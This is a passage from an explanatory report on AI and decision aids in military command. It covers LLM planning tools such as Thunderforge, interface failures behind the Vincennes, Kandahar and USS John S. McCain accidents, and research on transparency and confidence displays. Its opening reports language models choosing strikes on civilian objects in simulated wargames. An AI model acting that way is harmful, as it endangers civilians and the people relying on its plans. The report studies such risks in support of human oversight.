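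The choice of supplier could also affect who gets hurt. In Drinkall's simulated conflicts, Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. But a military that replaces one model with another should repeat its tests, even if the plans look the same.

### What the US military uses now

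By the end of 2024, according to Drinkall, US agencies could use Anthropic's Claude on a classified network, and Scale AI had adapted Meta's Llama for military planning. In March 2025 the Pentagon gave Scale AI and its partners a contract for Thunderforge, a system meant to draft plans and orders and test them in simulated wargames. Its first users were to be the commands responsible for Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

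Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36 per cent cut in planning time and mentions results from Thunderforge. The figure comes from the company's own marketing and needs independent confirmation. It is still more believable for a headquarters than the speeds in DASH-2, because a staff has much more to do than generate options.

The Pentagon also offers its personnel general-purpose AI tools through GenAI.mil. ExecutiveGov reported plans to launch ChatGPT there in July 2026. General access makes it harder to control how people use a model. An officer could ask a chatbot for three courses of action without giving it the fuel calculations and map data that a specialised planning tool might provide. The answer might still look as professional as one from the specialised tool.

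Less is known about what language models did in the 2026 war with Iran. Maven's language functions ran on Claude, but the published totals of targets struck do not separate their contribution from that of Maven's other software. Admiral Cooper said that AI helped his staff process information quickly, but he could have meant a language model that summarised reports or software without one.

Seck (2026), in *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury*, reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations command, credited an AI tool with saving aircraft during the US campaign against Iran. Many AI tools are not language models, so his claim is not evidence that a chatbot planned the flights. To establish what a language model contributed to a particular mission, investigators would need the staff's requests, the model's answers and a record of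 what people changed before the aircraft took off.

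## How screens and controls have caused fatal mistakes

In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Investigators had an unusually full record of what people saw and did, because the ship's Aegis combat system logged every track and every button that operators pressed at its command consoles. The recordings show the aircraft climbing steadily, but several crew members remembered it descending.

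### USS Vincennes and the wrong aircraft type

Iran Air Flight 655 took off on the morning of 3 July from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship turned so hard to bring the other into action that equipment fell over in the combat information centre. About seven minutes after the ship's radar detected the airliner, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. Two missiles destroyed the plane, killing all 290 people on board.

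The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the crew's first serious mistake was to label the airliner an F-14 fighter. The airliner's IFF equipment sent only a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the sailor responsible for identification briefly saw a Mode II code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s.

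Fogarty traced this to how the IFF console worked. It accepted replies only from a certain area, called the range gate, and the operator had to move the gate by hand. The sailor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship while the gate stayed near the airport, where a military aircraft on the ground probably answered the query. Atmospheric conditions that day could have carried that aircraft's signal much further than usual.

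When an operator selected an aircraft, this console kept querying the place the aircraft had left, though the operator could easily think it was querying the aircraft itself. Fogarty recommended that the Navy find a way to make the gate, the area being queried, follow the selected track.

### A number without a direction

The second mistake concerned altitude. The commanders followed the battle mainly on four large screens, which showed each track's position, course and speed but could not show its altitude in real time. To see the altitude, an operator had to select the track and read a number on a small text display at their own console.

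A single altitude reading doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing, so the operator has to compare two readings or watch the number change. In the last minute before Rogers turned the firing key, the airliner climbed nearly 2,000 feet, or about 30 feet a second. An operator who looked at the display for five seconds would have seen the altitude change by only about 150 feet, for example from 11,800 to 11,950.

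About 20 to 30 seconds before the decision to fire, the tactical information coordinator, a sailor who reported on tracks over the ship's internal voice network, began to say that the aircraft's altitude was falling. Fogarty could not fully explain this. He suggested that the coordinator may have called out only the distance, which listeners took for altitude, or may have read the wrong number.

Either mistake is easy to imagine from the recorded figures. When the airliner was 12 nautical miles from the ship, its altitude was 12,370 feet, so "twelve" would have been right for both the distance and the altitude in thousands of feet. Anyone who then heard "twelve, eleven, ten" as altitudes would have thought the airliner was diving, when in fact it had climbed to 12,950 feet by the ten-mile point.

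The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the reports without checking his own display. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats and relied on this officer. Three other crew members also thought the aircraft was descending, though it is unclear whether they concluded this independently.

Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, soon repeated the error in public, saying that the aircraft had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty's inquiry later contradicted him on both the dive and the speed.

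### Was it the stress or the display?

Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked very well and that the crew had distorted what it showed them. He relied heavily on two Navy medical specialists, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack may unconsciously make the evidence fit that expectation. The coordinator was already convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, and a fighter that ignored repeated warnings might well be diving to attack.

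The ship's own radio warnings are good evidence for this view. Over about three minutes, the crew of Vincennes told the aircraft that its altitude was 4,000 feet, then 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000. Some of the crew were reading out correct, rising figures shortly before their colleagues became convinced the aircraft was descending. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, the captain saw an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat to his ship, though he was not in a gun battle and the airliner was not heading towards him.

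The stress explanation is still partly a reconstruction, because the two specialists arrived after the formal hearing had closed and nobody could measure what the coordinator had perceived. According to The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, the 1992 thesis *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* looked for causes in the organisation and the setting because earlier studies had centred on stress.

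Crowe supported Rogers's decision but put more weight on the display than Fogarty had. He and the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, visited a mock-up of the Aegis consoles and watched a partial reconstruction. Crowe concluded that the captain needed a way to separate crucial information from the rest without looking back and forth between screens. He suggested showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large display. Fogarty had also recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude there.

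Fogarty called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft has no hostile intent, yet the screens that the captain and his main assistants shared could not show it. This supports Crowe's point about the display. Stress and poor design can both explain the mistake, because a warship's crew may have to use its displays under attack. A display that works only for a calm operator with time to compare numbers is unsuitable for those conditions.

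It is less certain that a better display would have saved the airliner. Crowe thought the altitude error was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked, but General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The crew had also dismissed other evidence. When one officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, but the engagement continued. An arrow pointing upwards would have been harder to overlook than a changing number, but it would not have corrected the F-14 label.

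The controls also caused trouble. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a missile guidance radar, but the requests failed because the officer who had to authorise them had not completed the sequence. That officer pressed "engage" or "assign" and repeatedly got the message "select weapon". These difficulties could only have delayed the shooting, but they show how hard the consoles were to use in a hurry, particularly for an officer who had qualified only through on-the-job training.

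### The number that moved to another aircraft

The airliner's track number also changed. Vincennes first called it 4474, while Sides called it 4131. The data link connecting the ships matched both numbers to the same aircraft, and Vincennes adopted 4131. About three minutes later, the British destroyer HMS Manchester used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away.

According to a later theory, someone on Vincennes asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, and received information about the strike aircraft instead. The Aegis recordings give this theory some support. About two minutes before the missiles left the ship, an operator whose console had followed the airliner as 4474 selected that number again for five seconds. By then the number belonged to the strike aircraft, which was flying at 448 knots. The airliner never exceeded about 385 knots before the missiles hit it,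 but the ship's report afterwards gave its speed as 445 knots.

The match may be a coincidence. The recordings do not show that anyone passed on the wrong aircraft's details, and when the operator selected the strike aircraft, it was well above the 7,800 feet that several of the crew remembered. Fogarty's simpler explanation for that figure was that the airliner passed through about 7,800 feet half a minute after the missiles hit it, as it fell into the sea.

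Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" on the data link because no two aircraft had carried the number 4131 at the same time. But even if the software's records were correct, someone could still have been using the old number they had learned three minutes earlier. The reuse of 4474 was a fault in how the ships numbered aircraft, but nobody has shown that it contributed to the deaths.

### A new battery near Kandahar

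On 5 December 2001, an American B-52 dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on US special forces and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. The bomb killed three American soldiers and at least five Afghans, and wounded many others. The best-known explanation comes from an unnamed defence official who spoke to The Washington Post in March 2002, so it is less well established than the findings about Vincennes.

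According to the official, an Air Force controller on the ground was using a handheld GPS receiver to calculate the coordinates of a Taliban position. He had already done this for another aircraft, but the B-52 needed the coordinates in a different format. The battery ran out just after he finished the second calculation. When he replaced it, the receiver displayed its own location. He did not realise this and gave the B-52 those coordinates.

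The format of the numbers gave no hint of a problem, because the controller's position was just as valid a set of coordinates as the target's. The two places were also close together. Suppose a controller is at a latitude of 31.800 degrees and the target is two kilometres to the north. A degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so the target is at:

31.800 + 2 ÷ 111 = 31.818 degrees

A tired person in a battle could easily confuse 31.800 with 31.818. If the receiver had shown a row of zeros or a blank screen, the controller would have known at once that he had to enter the target again.

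The bomb's accuracy made the error more dangerous, because a satellite-guided bomb goes to the coordinates it receives. The bomber's crew could have caught the mistake if they had known exactly where the controller was and compared that position with the target coordinates. The official called this a training problem, since controllers needed to know how their receivers behaved after a battery change. That was true, but a controller who forgot would still see coordinates that looked correct.

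### USS John S. McCain

Early on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the crowded Singapore Strait when it turned across the tanker's path. The collision killed ten of the destroyer's sailors and injured 48. The destroyer's steering and engines had worked throughout, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*.

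At 5.19, the captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, saw that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. He ordered a second sailor, the lee helmsman, to take over the throttles at another console. The order was sensible, but while making the change on the touch screens, the sailors accidentally transferred the steering too. They also separated the two propellers' controls, which had been moving together.

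The helmsman found that he could no longer move the rudder and reported a loss of steering. He had been holding the rudder slightly to the right against the current, and the ship now began to drift left. Sanchez gave the order to slow down. The lee helmsman pulled back the throttle, but because the controls were now separate, this slowed only the left propeller. The right one stayed at the higher speed and turned the ship further left.

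About three minutes later, a sailor at the emergency steering station in the stern took control. He did not know that the station was already set to 33 degrees left rudder. The rudder swung hard left. Control moved between stations several more times, and the ships collided five minutes after Sanchez's order to split the work.

The bridge team wrongly believed the steering had failed, and they lost track of the tanker while watching their consoles and trying to fix it. Their belief was reasonable up to a point, because a helmsman whose wheel has no effect can't tell from that alone whether the steering has failed or someone else has control. The system's history may also have made a failure easier to believe. Longreads, summarising an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, reports that the system had been prone to false alarms and that engineers called it unstable.

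### What the investigators blamed

The Navy's first report attributed the collision mainly to complacency, overconfidence and failure to follow procedures aboard the ship (USNI News, *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report*, 2017). It also found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, Sanchez, had proper training in how to use the console when the steering failed. Sanchez had ignored advice to put a larger, more experienced team on duty for the strait. He pleaded guilty to negligence in May 2018, according to Professional Mariner.

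In *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and poor procedures on the bridge. The NTSB also listed the crew's failure to warn nearby ships as a contributing factor.

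It partly blamed the controls too. The destroyer was steering in a backup manual mode, which allowed the accidental transfer because one station could take control without the agreement of the station that had it. Another finding, which PassageMaker reprinted, was that the design of the touch-screen system "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision".

Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* therefore overstates the case in its headline, but it quotes the NTSB's useful explanation of what touch screens lack. A sailor can feel a mechanical throttle move and see its position. If two levers are side by side, the sailor can tell at a glance or by touch that one is further back than the other. On a touch screen, the sailor has to look at the right part of the display and interpret it.

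The Navy decided in 2019 to put physical throttles and traditional steering controls back on its destroyers. TechSpot's *The US Navy is replacing touchscreen controls with mechanical versions* reports that it planned to start with USS Ramage in the summer of 2020 and later convert the whole class. Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, said that throttles were probably the most common request from crews. He added that no Navy specification covered the design of the bridge, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019).

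Levers would have made it much easier to see the second mistake on McCain, which was slowing only one propeller. They would have helped less with the first, because a wheel or lever doesn't by itself show which station is in control.

### Five faults that can occur in any system

These accidents involved very different equipment, but in each of them a display or control allowed a reasonable and dangerous misunderstanding.

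| Fault | Example | What a user could easily believe | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden mode | McCain's throttles | Pulling back slows the whole ship | It slowed one propeller |
| Missing trend | Altitude on Vincennes | The aircraft is descending | It was climbing |
| Reused label | Track 4474 | The number still means the airliner | It meant a jet over 100 miles away |
| Unclear control authority | McCain's steering | The steering has failed | Another station had it |
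| Reset to a plausible but wrong value | The GPS receiver | These are the target's coordinates | They were the controller's own |

A mode is a state of a system that changes what a control or display means. The range gate on Vincennes was a hidden mode, and so was the automatic setting that made a Patriot launcher fire in 2003 when its crew only meant to get it ready. An operator can easily remember the mode of one system that has three, but five such systems can be in 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The operator does not have to learn all 243, but does have to know five current settings, any of which may have changed while they were looking at something else. An investigator's finding that the operator forgot the mode may be accurate, but it does not reduce the number of settings the next operator has to remember.

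When a display doesn't show whether altitude is rising or falling, the problem grows with the number of tracks. An officer watching one aircraft may notice that it is climbing. With 12 aircraft, the officer has to read 12 altitudes, remember them and read them all again. At two seconds per reading, this takes 48 seconds, during which Flight 655 would have climbed about 1,500 feet. An officer who fails to do this has made an error, but a replacement would face the same unrealistic task.

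Linked systems also create more labels for the same object. If five ships detect the same aircraft and each gives it a different number, four of those numbers must be dropped and can then be reused for something else. The software makes the change instantly, but people may keep saying the old number or have it written on a notepad. More careful operators would make fewer of these mistakes, but they would still have to notice a change that happened on another ship.

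It becomes harder to tell who has control as more stations are able to take it. Three stations allow six possible handovers, since each can pass control to either of the other two, and five stations allow 20. The same problem arises when a pilot, a ground station and an AI planner can all direct one drone. If the drone turns unexpectedly, the pilot may think it is faulty when the command came from the ground station or the planner. The sailors on USS John S. McCain pressed the wrong controls, but a different crew could still have transferred the steering by accident and been unable to see which station had it.

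More devices also mean more resets. If a receiver loses power once in every 50 hours of use on average, someone who depends on five will see this happen about every ten hours. After restarting, one device may return to its last setting, another to a factory setting and a third to its own position. A controller who remembers these differences in training may forget them under fire.

### Why most crews got away with it

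The best argument for blaming operators is that so many others used the same equipment safely. If the design were the whole cause, there should have been far more accidents. According to gCaptain, the McCain's type of bridge system had been in service for years without a major accident, because sailors found ways to make do. Many soldiers must also have changed the batteries in their GPS receivers without calling in a strike on their own position.

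A design can be dangerous even if it rarely leads to a death. Suppose sailors across a fleet transfer control between stations 1,000 times a month, and one transfer in 10,000 goes badly wrong. The fleet will have a serious error about every ten months, even though sailors almost always do the procedure correctly. Training that halves the error rate would extend the interval to about 20 months. That improvement is worthwhile, but each new group of sailors will need the same training, and an error may still happen in a crowded strait.

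Punishing the person who made the last error may do little to prevent the next one. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) records that the defence secretary ordered the withdrawal of an administrative censure after the Vincennes shooting. Enforcing the censure would not have put the altitude on the large screens. Sanchez, by contrast, had ignored specific advice about staffing the bridge, so holding him responsible may encourage other captains to listen, but it would not help a helmsman work out which station controlled the steering.

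Changing the equipment has its own risks. The lee helmsman on McCain was on loan from a cruiser with a very different console. While the Navy replaces touch screens with levers one destroyer at a time, sailors who move between ships may again face unfamiliar controls.

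## Interface designs that help people decide, and the evidence for them

After USS Vincennes shot down the airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). One aim was a better display for the two people who decide whether a warship fires: the captain and the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf.

The researchers began by watching experienced crews use their ordinary equipment in simulated missions near a coast. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes mistakes much like those on Vincennes. Crews mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Some decided early whether a track was a threat and kept that view whatever they learned later. The missions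 were simulated, so people can evidently make such errors without the fear of a real attack.

### What TADMUS put on the screen

The prototype used data that the ship already had, and arranged it so that officers had fewer numbers to remember and compare.

| Display | What the officer saw | Error it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Track history | A plot of the track's altitude and distance over time, with the reach of each side's weapons | Forgetting what the aircraft did earlier |
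| Basis for assessment | Evidence for and against a threat, and the assumptions behind each view | Clinging to a first impression |
| Response manager | A bar for each planned action, from the earliest to the latest useful moment | Forgetting to warn an aircraft or defend the ship |
| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing which readings fitted a known threat | Misjudging what kind of aircraft it was |
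| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent tracks, in order | Fixating on one track |

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) distinguishes status displays, which show the situation, from command displays, which give an instruction without the reasons. An officer who sees only "engage" has to infer the reasons before checking whether they are good. The paper cites research in which people understood a system's state more accurately with a status display. Officers who tried early versions of the paper's prototype also wanted to see the raw data before they fired.

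For Flight 655, the history plot would have shown a line rising steadily as the aircraft came closer. The evidence list would have put the climb on one side and the Mode II code on the other. But the code was a mistake, and the prototype could only sort the evidence it received.

### The test with eight crews

Eight expert Navy teams each played four scenarios in a simulator, two with the prototype beside their usual equipment and two without it. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in which many ambiguous aircraft appeared in a short time. At set moments, the experimenters asked the teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

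Teams with the prototype identified significantly more of the critical tracks early in the scenario and halfway through. The difference disappeared late in the scenario, perhaps because the dangerous tracks had become obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also more likely to defend the ship in time against an imminent threat.

They warned roughly as many aircraft as before and aimed their fire-control radar at roughly as many. Several experts thought these were poor measures, since a commander may rightly avoid provoking an aircraft that seems harmless. That is a fair point, but the test still provides good evidence of faster defence and little evidence of greater restraint, which was needed in the case of Flight 655.

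Perhaps the most convincing evidence comes from the crews' conversations. About a fifth of their messages were attempts to clear something up. With the prototype, fewer of these concerned speed, altitude or electronic identification, all of which it displayed. Questions about where a track was on the map were just as common, but the prototype was not linked to the map. If the crews had only been trying harder with new equipment, both kinds of question should have become rarer.

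The prototype took up a lot of the officers' attention. Observers who checked once a minute found them looking at it 66 per cent of the time, though some of this must have replaced time spent searching other screens or asking colleagues. The officers found the graphical displays easier to use than the ones that were mostly text. They disliked the coloured squares, which the developers later dropped.

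Morrison and colleagues could not measure what each display contributed. They write that the evidence list makes mistaken attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft less likely, but they base this on the officers' opinions of the list. The refined version also had an arrow showing whether a track's altitude was rising or falling, much like the fix Admiral Crowe suggested in 1988. The team was still testing that version when it published these results.

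### Showing an aid's reasons and doubts

TADMUS left nearly all the judgement to the officers. An aid that recommends a plan creates a different problem, because its user has to know when to reject the advice. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of transparency, which here means how well a user can see what an aid is doing and why. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, sets out its three levels. For the fast object approaching the airfield, they might look like this:

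- Level 1, the aid's goal and proposed action: engage this track first.
- Level 2, its reasons: no IFF reply, high speed, heading for the runway.
- Level 3, what it expects and how sure it is: the object will arrive in 40 seconds, but the IFF has missed other friendly aircraft tonight.

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested a similar arrangement. Participants sent uncrewed vehicles on simulated missions, eight with each of three displays, using an aid that offered a first and a second choice of plan. In three of every eight missions, the aid's first choice was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence.

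| What the screen showed | Accepted right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan only | About 76% | About 55% | 68% |
| The plan and the reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| The plan, the reasons and the uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

The acceptance and rejection rates come from Bhaskara's summary. The last column weights them to reflect that the advice was right in five missions out of eight and wrong in the other three. Someone who accepted all the advice would have been right 62.5 per cent of the time, and people who saw only the plan did little better.

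Stating the uncertainty helped mainly when the advice was wrong. Each statement named a specific uncertainty, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed, which gave participants something to check. Mercado and colleagues found no increase in workload or response time, although earlier research had found that both increased.

An aid that is wrong three times in eight makes checking unusually worthwhile. Suppose another aid is wrong only once in 100 times, and people with the fullest display still accept 89 per cent of its right advice and reject 81 per cent of its wrong advice:

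0.99 × 89% + 0.01 × 81% = 89%

Accepting all of the aid's advice would make 99 per cent of decisions correct. People would probably reject less of the advice once they knew how good it was, so the real gap should be smaller. If the one error in 100 is a strike on a school, while wrongly rejecting a plan causes a ten-minute delay, the extra rejections may be worth it.

### When extra information does harm

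Bhaskara's review covers five sets of experiments, and in some of them people did worse with more information. In a study by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy with an aid that suggested new routes. One display gave the reason for a suggestion, such as dense fog ahead, and another also gave the age of the report about the fog. The age seemed to create ambiguity without helping people decide. People still need to know how old a report is, though, since an old one misled the planners who struck the school in Minab. A better display might explain what the age means, for instance that fog at this time of year usually clears within the hour.

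Another of the studies, by Selkowitz and colleagues, found that showing reasons and predicted outcomes improved situation awareness, but the improvement disappeared when the screen also showed uncertainty. Both results suggest that designers should add a line to the screen only if the user can do something with it.

Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports that fuller explanations made people more willing to agree with the aid in two earlier experiments, one of them in Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants made better decisions overall, but mostly because they accepted more correct advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with fuller explanations rejected less of the wrong advice and were worse at telling correct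 advice from wrong advice.

A likely cause is that an explanation can be accurate and still leave out the fact that matters. For example, an aid may correctly report that a target is close, lightly defended and within range, but not that the building is now a school. Reading the explanation more carefully would not help, because it does not contain that fact.

The evidence on reading time is mixed. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested 34 ship's navigators with an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Showing more of the system's reasoning improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. In the 2024 experiment, people with fuller explanations decided faster, probably because they had less to work out themselves. But that screen had a fixed layout, and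 participants used it 100 times. A new explanation in ordinary prose, such as one written by a language model, takes longer to read, and readers don't know where in it to look for the weak point.

Bhaskara notes that Chen and her colleagues did not think every situation needed all three levels. When time is short, the proposed action and its expected outcome may be enough. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) found that letting users choose how much to see did not make their decisions more accurate than a fixed setting did.

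### Graded alarms and confidence labels

A graded alarm has at least one step between the "off" and "on" of an ordinary alarm, such as "possible threat" or "likely threat". It should keep a crew from treating a weak warning like a strong one, or from ignoring both.

Suppose the aid that gave 59 warnings in a night, 9.5 of them right on average, could mark 12 as likely threats and the other 47 as possible threats. If seven of the likely threats and 2.5 of the possible ones were real, 58 per cent of the "likely" warnings would be right, and 5 per cent of the "possible" ones. The crew could deal with the 12 first, but if it learned to ignore the others, it would miss the 2.5 real threats among them, a quarter of the ten hostile tracks.

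The 2024 paper describes a similar result from an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots used an aid to respond to ice on their aircraft. Pilots who could see the aid's current confidence were less likely to make errors by following it. However, many did the opposite of its advice when its confidence was low, even though some of that advice was right.

The evidence is mixed. Wiczorek and Manzey found benefits from alarms with three levels instead of two. Bartlett and McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots, with an aid that gave its certainty as a rating, as odds or as a percentage. None of these formats helped people use the aid better.

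The 2024 experiment tested confidence labels and explanations together. In it, 131 undergraduates each chose vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per mission and advice from an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time. For about half the students, the advice also carried a label saying the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. When the label said "somewhat", these students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, took longer and found the work harder. Overall, the labels made no difference to accuracy. Fuller explanations improved accuracy with or without the labels.

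The students used the labels to decide how readily to agree, but a label does not show which advice is wrong. Mercado's statements about uncertainty named something specific, such as the fog. This may be why they helped, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Grading still looks useful for deciding which of many warnings to look at first, but it is a weaker guide to whether a particular warning is true.

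### Asking for the user's judgement first

Another design shows the raw data first, asks the officer to choose "friendly", "hostile" or "unsure", and only then reveals the software's label. This should make it harder for a wrong label to shape what the officer sees in the data.

It can also make the officer's opinion count as separate evidence. Suppose an officer working alone would call 80 per cent of hostile tracks hostile, and 10 per cent of harmless ones, which makes "hostile" eight times as likely for a real threat. With one hostile track per 99 harmless ones, and an aid whose warning multiplies the odds by 19, agreement between the two gives:

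1 × 19 × 8 : 99 = 152 : 99, or a probability of 61%

If the officer had seen the label and merely agreed with it, the probability would stay at 16 per cent. To justify the higher figure, the officer would need evidence from a source other than the radar behind the aid's warning, such as the flight schedule or a radio call.

All the cadets in the West Point experiment answered before seeing the advice, and they followed wrong advice fairly rarely. But the experiment can't show whether this order helped, because that would have required showing half the cadets the advice before they answered.

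Answering first could also backfire. The TADMUS crews tended to hold on to their first view of a track, and committing to an answer might strengthen that habit. An officer who wrongly chose "hostile" might then dismiss a correct "friendly" label.

The time this method takes depends on how many tracks the officer must judge. At ten seconds each, judging all 1,000 tracks in a night would take nearly three hours, while judging only the 59 that the aid flags would take about ten minutes. But if the question appears only for flagged tracks, the officer will soon realise that being asked means the aid has flagged the track. The designer would have to mix in some unflagged tracks, which would take the officer more time. The method suits a planning staff or a targeting cell better than a Patriot crew facing an incoming missile.

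### Automation that takes on more as workload rises

Adaptive automation gives the software more of the work when the operator is busy and returns that work to the operator afterwards. It should prevent overload during a raid without leaving people idle and out of practice for the rest of the day. Cummings and colleagues cite studies in which it improved performance and situation awareness and reduced workload.

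Taking some requests off an operator at the right moment could greatly shorten delays. In the earlier queueing example, an operator got a 20-second request every 22 seconds, and requests waited an average of 200 seconds. If software took over a random quarter of the requests, the average wait would fall to about 43 seconds.

It is hard to know when automation should give an operator more help. One option is to set the level of help by mission stage, so that a drone operator gets more during a bombing run than on the flight there. Cummings and colleagues object that such rules fail when something unexpected happens, and that some operators need help much sooner than others. Another option is to monitor the operator's mental state. They describe a research project called the Cognitive Cockpit, which estimated a pilot's mental state partly from bodily signals. They think the readings were too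 noisy and varied too much between people for use in service.

That judgement is about two decades old and sensors have improved, but the problem remains. If the workload estimates from the 2021 swarm exercise, which relied on a faulty noise meter, had controlled the automation, software might have taken over vehicles from a commander who was coping well.

When a system changes modes without being asked, its operators may also not know which mode it is in. If a Patriot battery switched itself from semi-automatic to automatic because the crew was busy, the officer would have to notice the change when the workload was highest.

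A safer version lets the software offer help and wait for the operator to accept. Each offer adds an interruption, so the operator might instead set a rule beforehand, such as having the software take over routine radio reports whenever more than ten tracks need attention. Reports are a good choice because a mistaken handover does little harm, but control of firing is a bad choice.

### One command for a whole group

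With group commands, like those in the swarm exercise, the user sees a few groups, each with a task, instead of dozens of separate drones. This saves time and should keep the user from forgetting a vehicle.

Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues show how this might look in a fighter cockpit. Their mock-up has a map beside a summary of the current plan, which uses icons and three progress bars. Items appear in white or grey but turn yellow or red if they exceed their limits. The pilot can select the yellow or red items for details. When the software proposes new plans, it shows them in the same format so the pilot can compare them.

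German air force pilots liked the icons and bars but thought the display gave too much detail about risk. They disliked a text schedule and asked for something more like a map. These are workshop opinions, not measurements, although the TADMUS officers made a similar complaint about text.

A summary of a group of drones can hide a problem with one of them. If four drones have 95 per cent of their fuel and a fifth has 20 per cent, the group average is 80 per cent, which seems adequate. The display should therefore also show the worst value in the group and give the operator a quick way to find that drone.

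### Showing which sources work

The watch team on USS Gettysburg did not know that its IFF was failing. A panel that lists every source and marks its data as healthy, old or conflicting should prevent this error. In the invented example, knowing about the fault lowered the estimated chance that a silent track was a missile from 71 per cent to 9 per cent.

The evidence for such a panel is indirect. Hutchins and colleagues cite a study of Army intelligence analysts, who were less inclined to favour evidence for their existing view when the display showed how uncertain the enemy's positions were. They argue that missing data can matter as much as the data on the screen. The later TADMUS prototype also applied the idea to weapons, with a list that would automatically show when a weapon had gone offline.

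A count of IFF replies is more useful than a green light for "IFF on", which would not have been enough for Gettysburg because the equipment worked some of the time. Suppose the crew knows of nine friendly aircraft nearby, and a working IFF misses each of them 2 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, it would miss four or more aircraft in fewer than one in 50,000 checks. A display showing "IFF: 5 of 9 known friendly aircraft answering" would therefore point to a fault almost at once.

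The same count could mislead a crew when an aircraft's own IFF has failed, as it had on the Tornado that Patriot shot down in 2003. If every other aircraft had been answering, a high count would have made the Tornado look more suspicious. But IFF performed so badly during that war that the crew would probably have seen from the count that a missing reply meant little.

Showing disagreement is harder, because the software has to identify which records describe the same thing. It could compare a Link 16 position with a radar track, or a target's label with an analyst's later note. Slight differences are common, so a panel that flagged all of them would add false alarms. The panel should flag only differences that would change the decision, such as "friendly" against "hostile" or "military" against "school".

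### Students, simulators and real crews

Nearly all the measurements come from simulators or desktop computers. The 2024 experiment used undergraduates with an average age of 20, and all five sets of studies in Bhaskara's review used simulated tasks. TADMUS tested experienced naval officers and Van de Merwe's study used navigators, but neither put anyone in a real emergency. The swarm exercise used real vehicles outdoors, but had only two commanders.

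Results from students have some value because students and officers have similar limits on memory and attention. They may even understate some benefits. An officer has more to do at once, so a display that saves a few seconds could help more on a ship than in a laboratory. But experience may also reduce the benefit. Morrison and colleagues expected larger effects with less experienced crews, because the experts in their study already coped well with the old equipment.

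How often the aid is wrong may matter more than who uses it. Researchers need many errors to collect enough data, which is partly why the aid the students used failed in a quarter of missions. An officer who has not seen an error in six months may stop reading the explanations, however clear they are, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

### A track panel for the airfield

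The Patriot officer defending the airfield has between 10 and 60 seconds to identify a track. Suppose the fast object is a friendly jet whose IFF reply has not reached the battery. A panel based on this evidence might show:

| Part of the panel | What the officer sees | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | "9,400 feet, descending", beside a plot of altitude against distance | With plotted histories, TADMUS crews had fewer questions about speed and altitude |
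| Firing mode | "Will not fire without your order" | In 2003 a launcher fired when the director only meant to get it ready |
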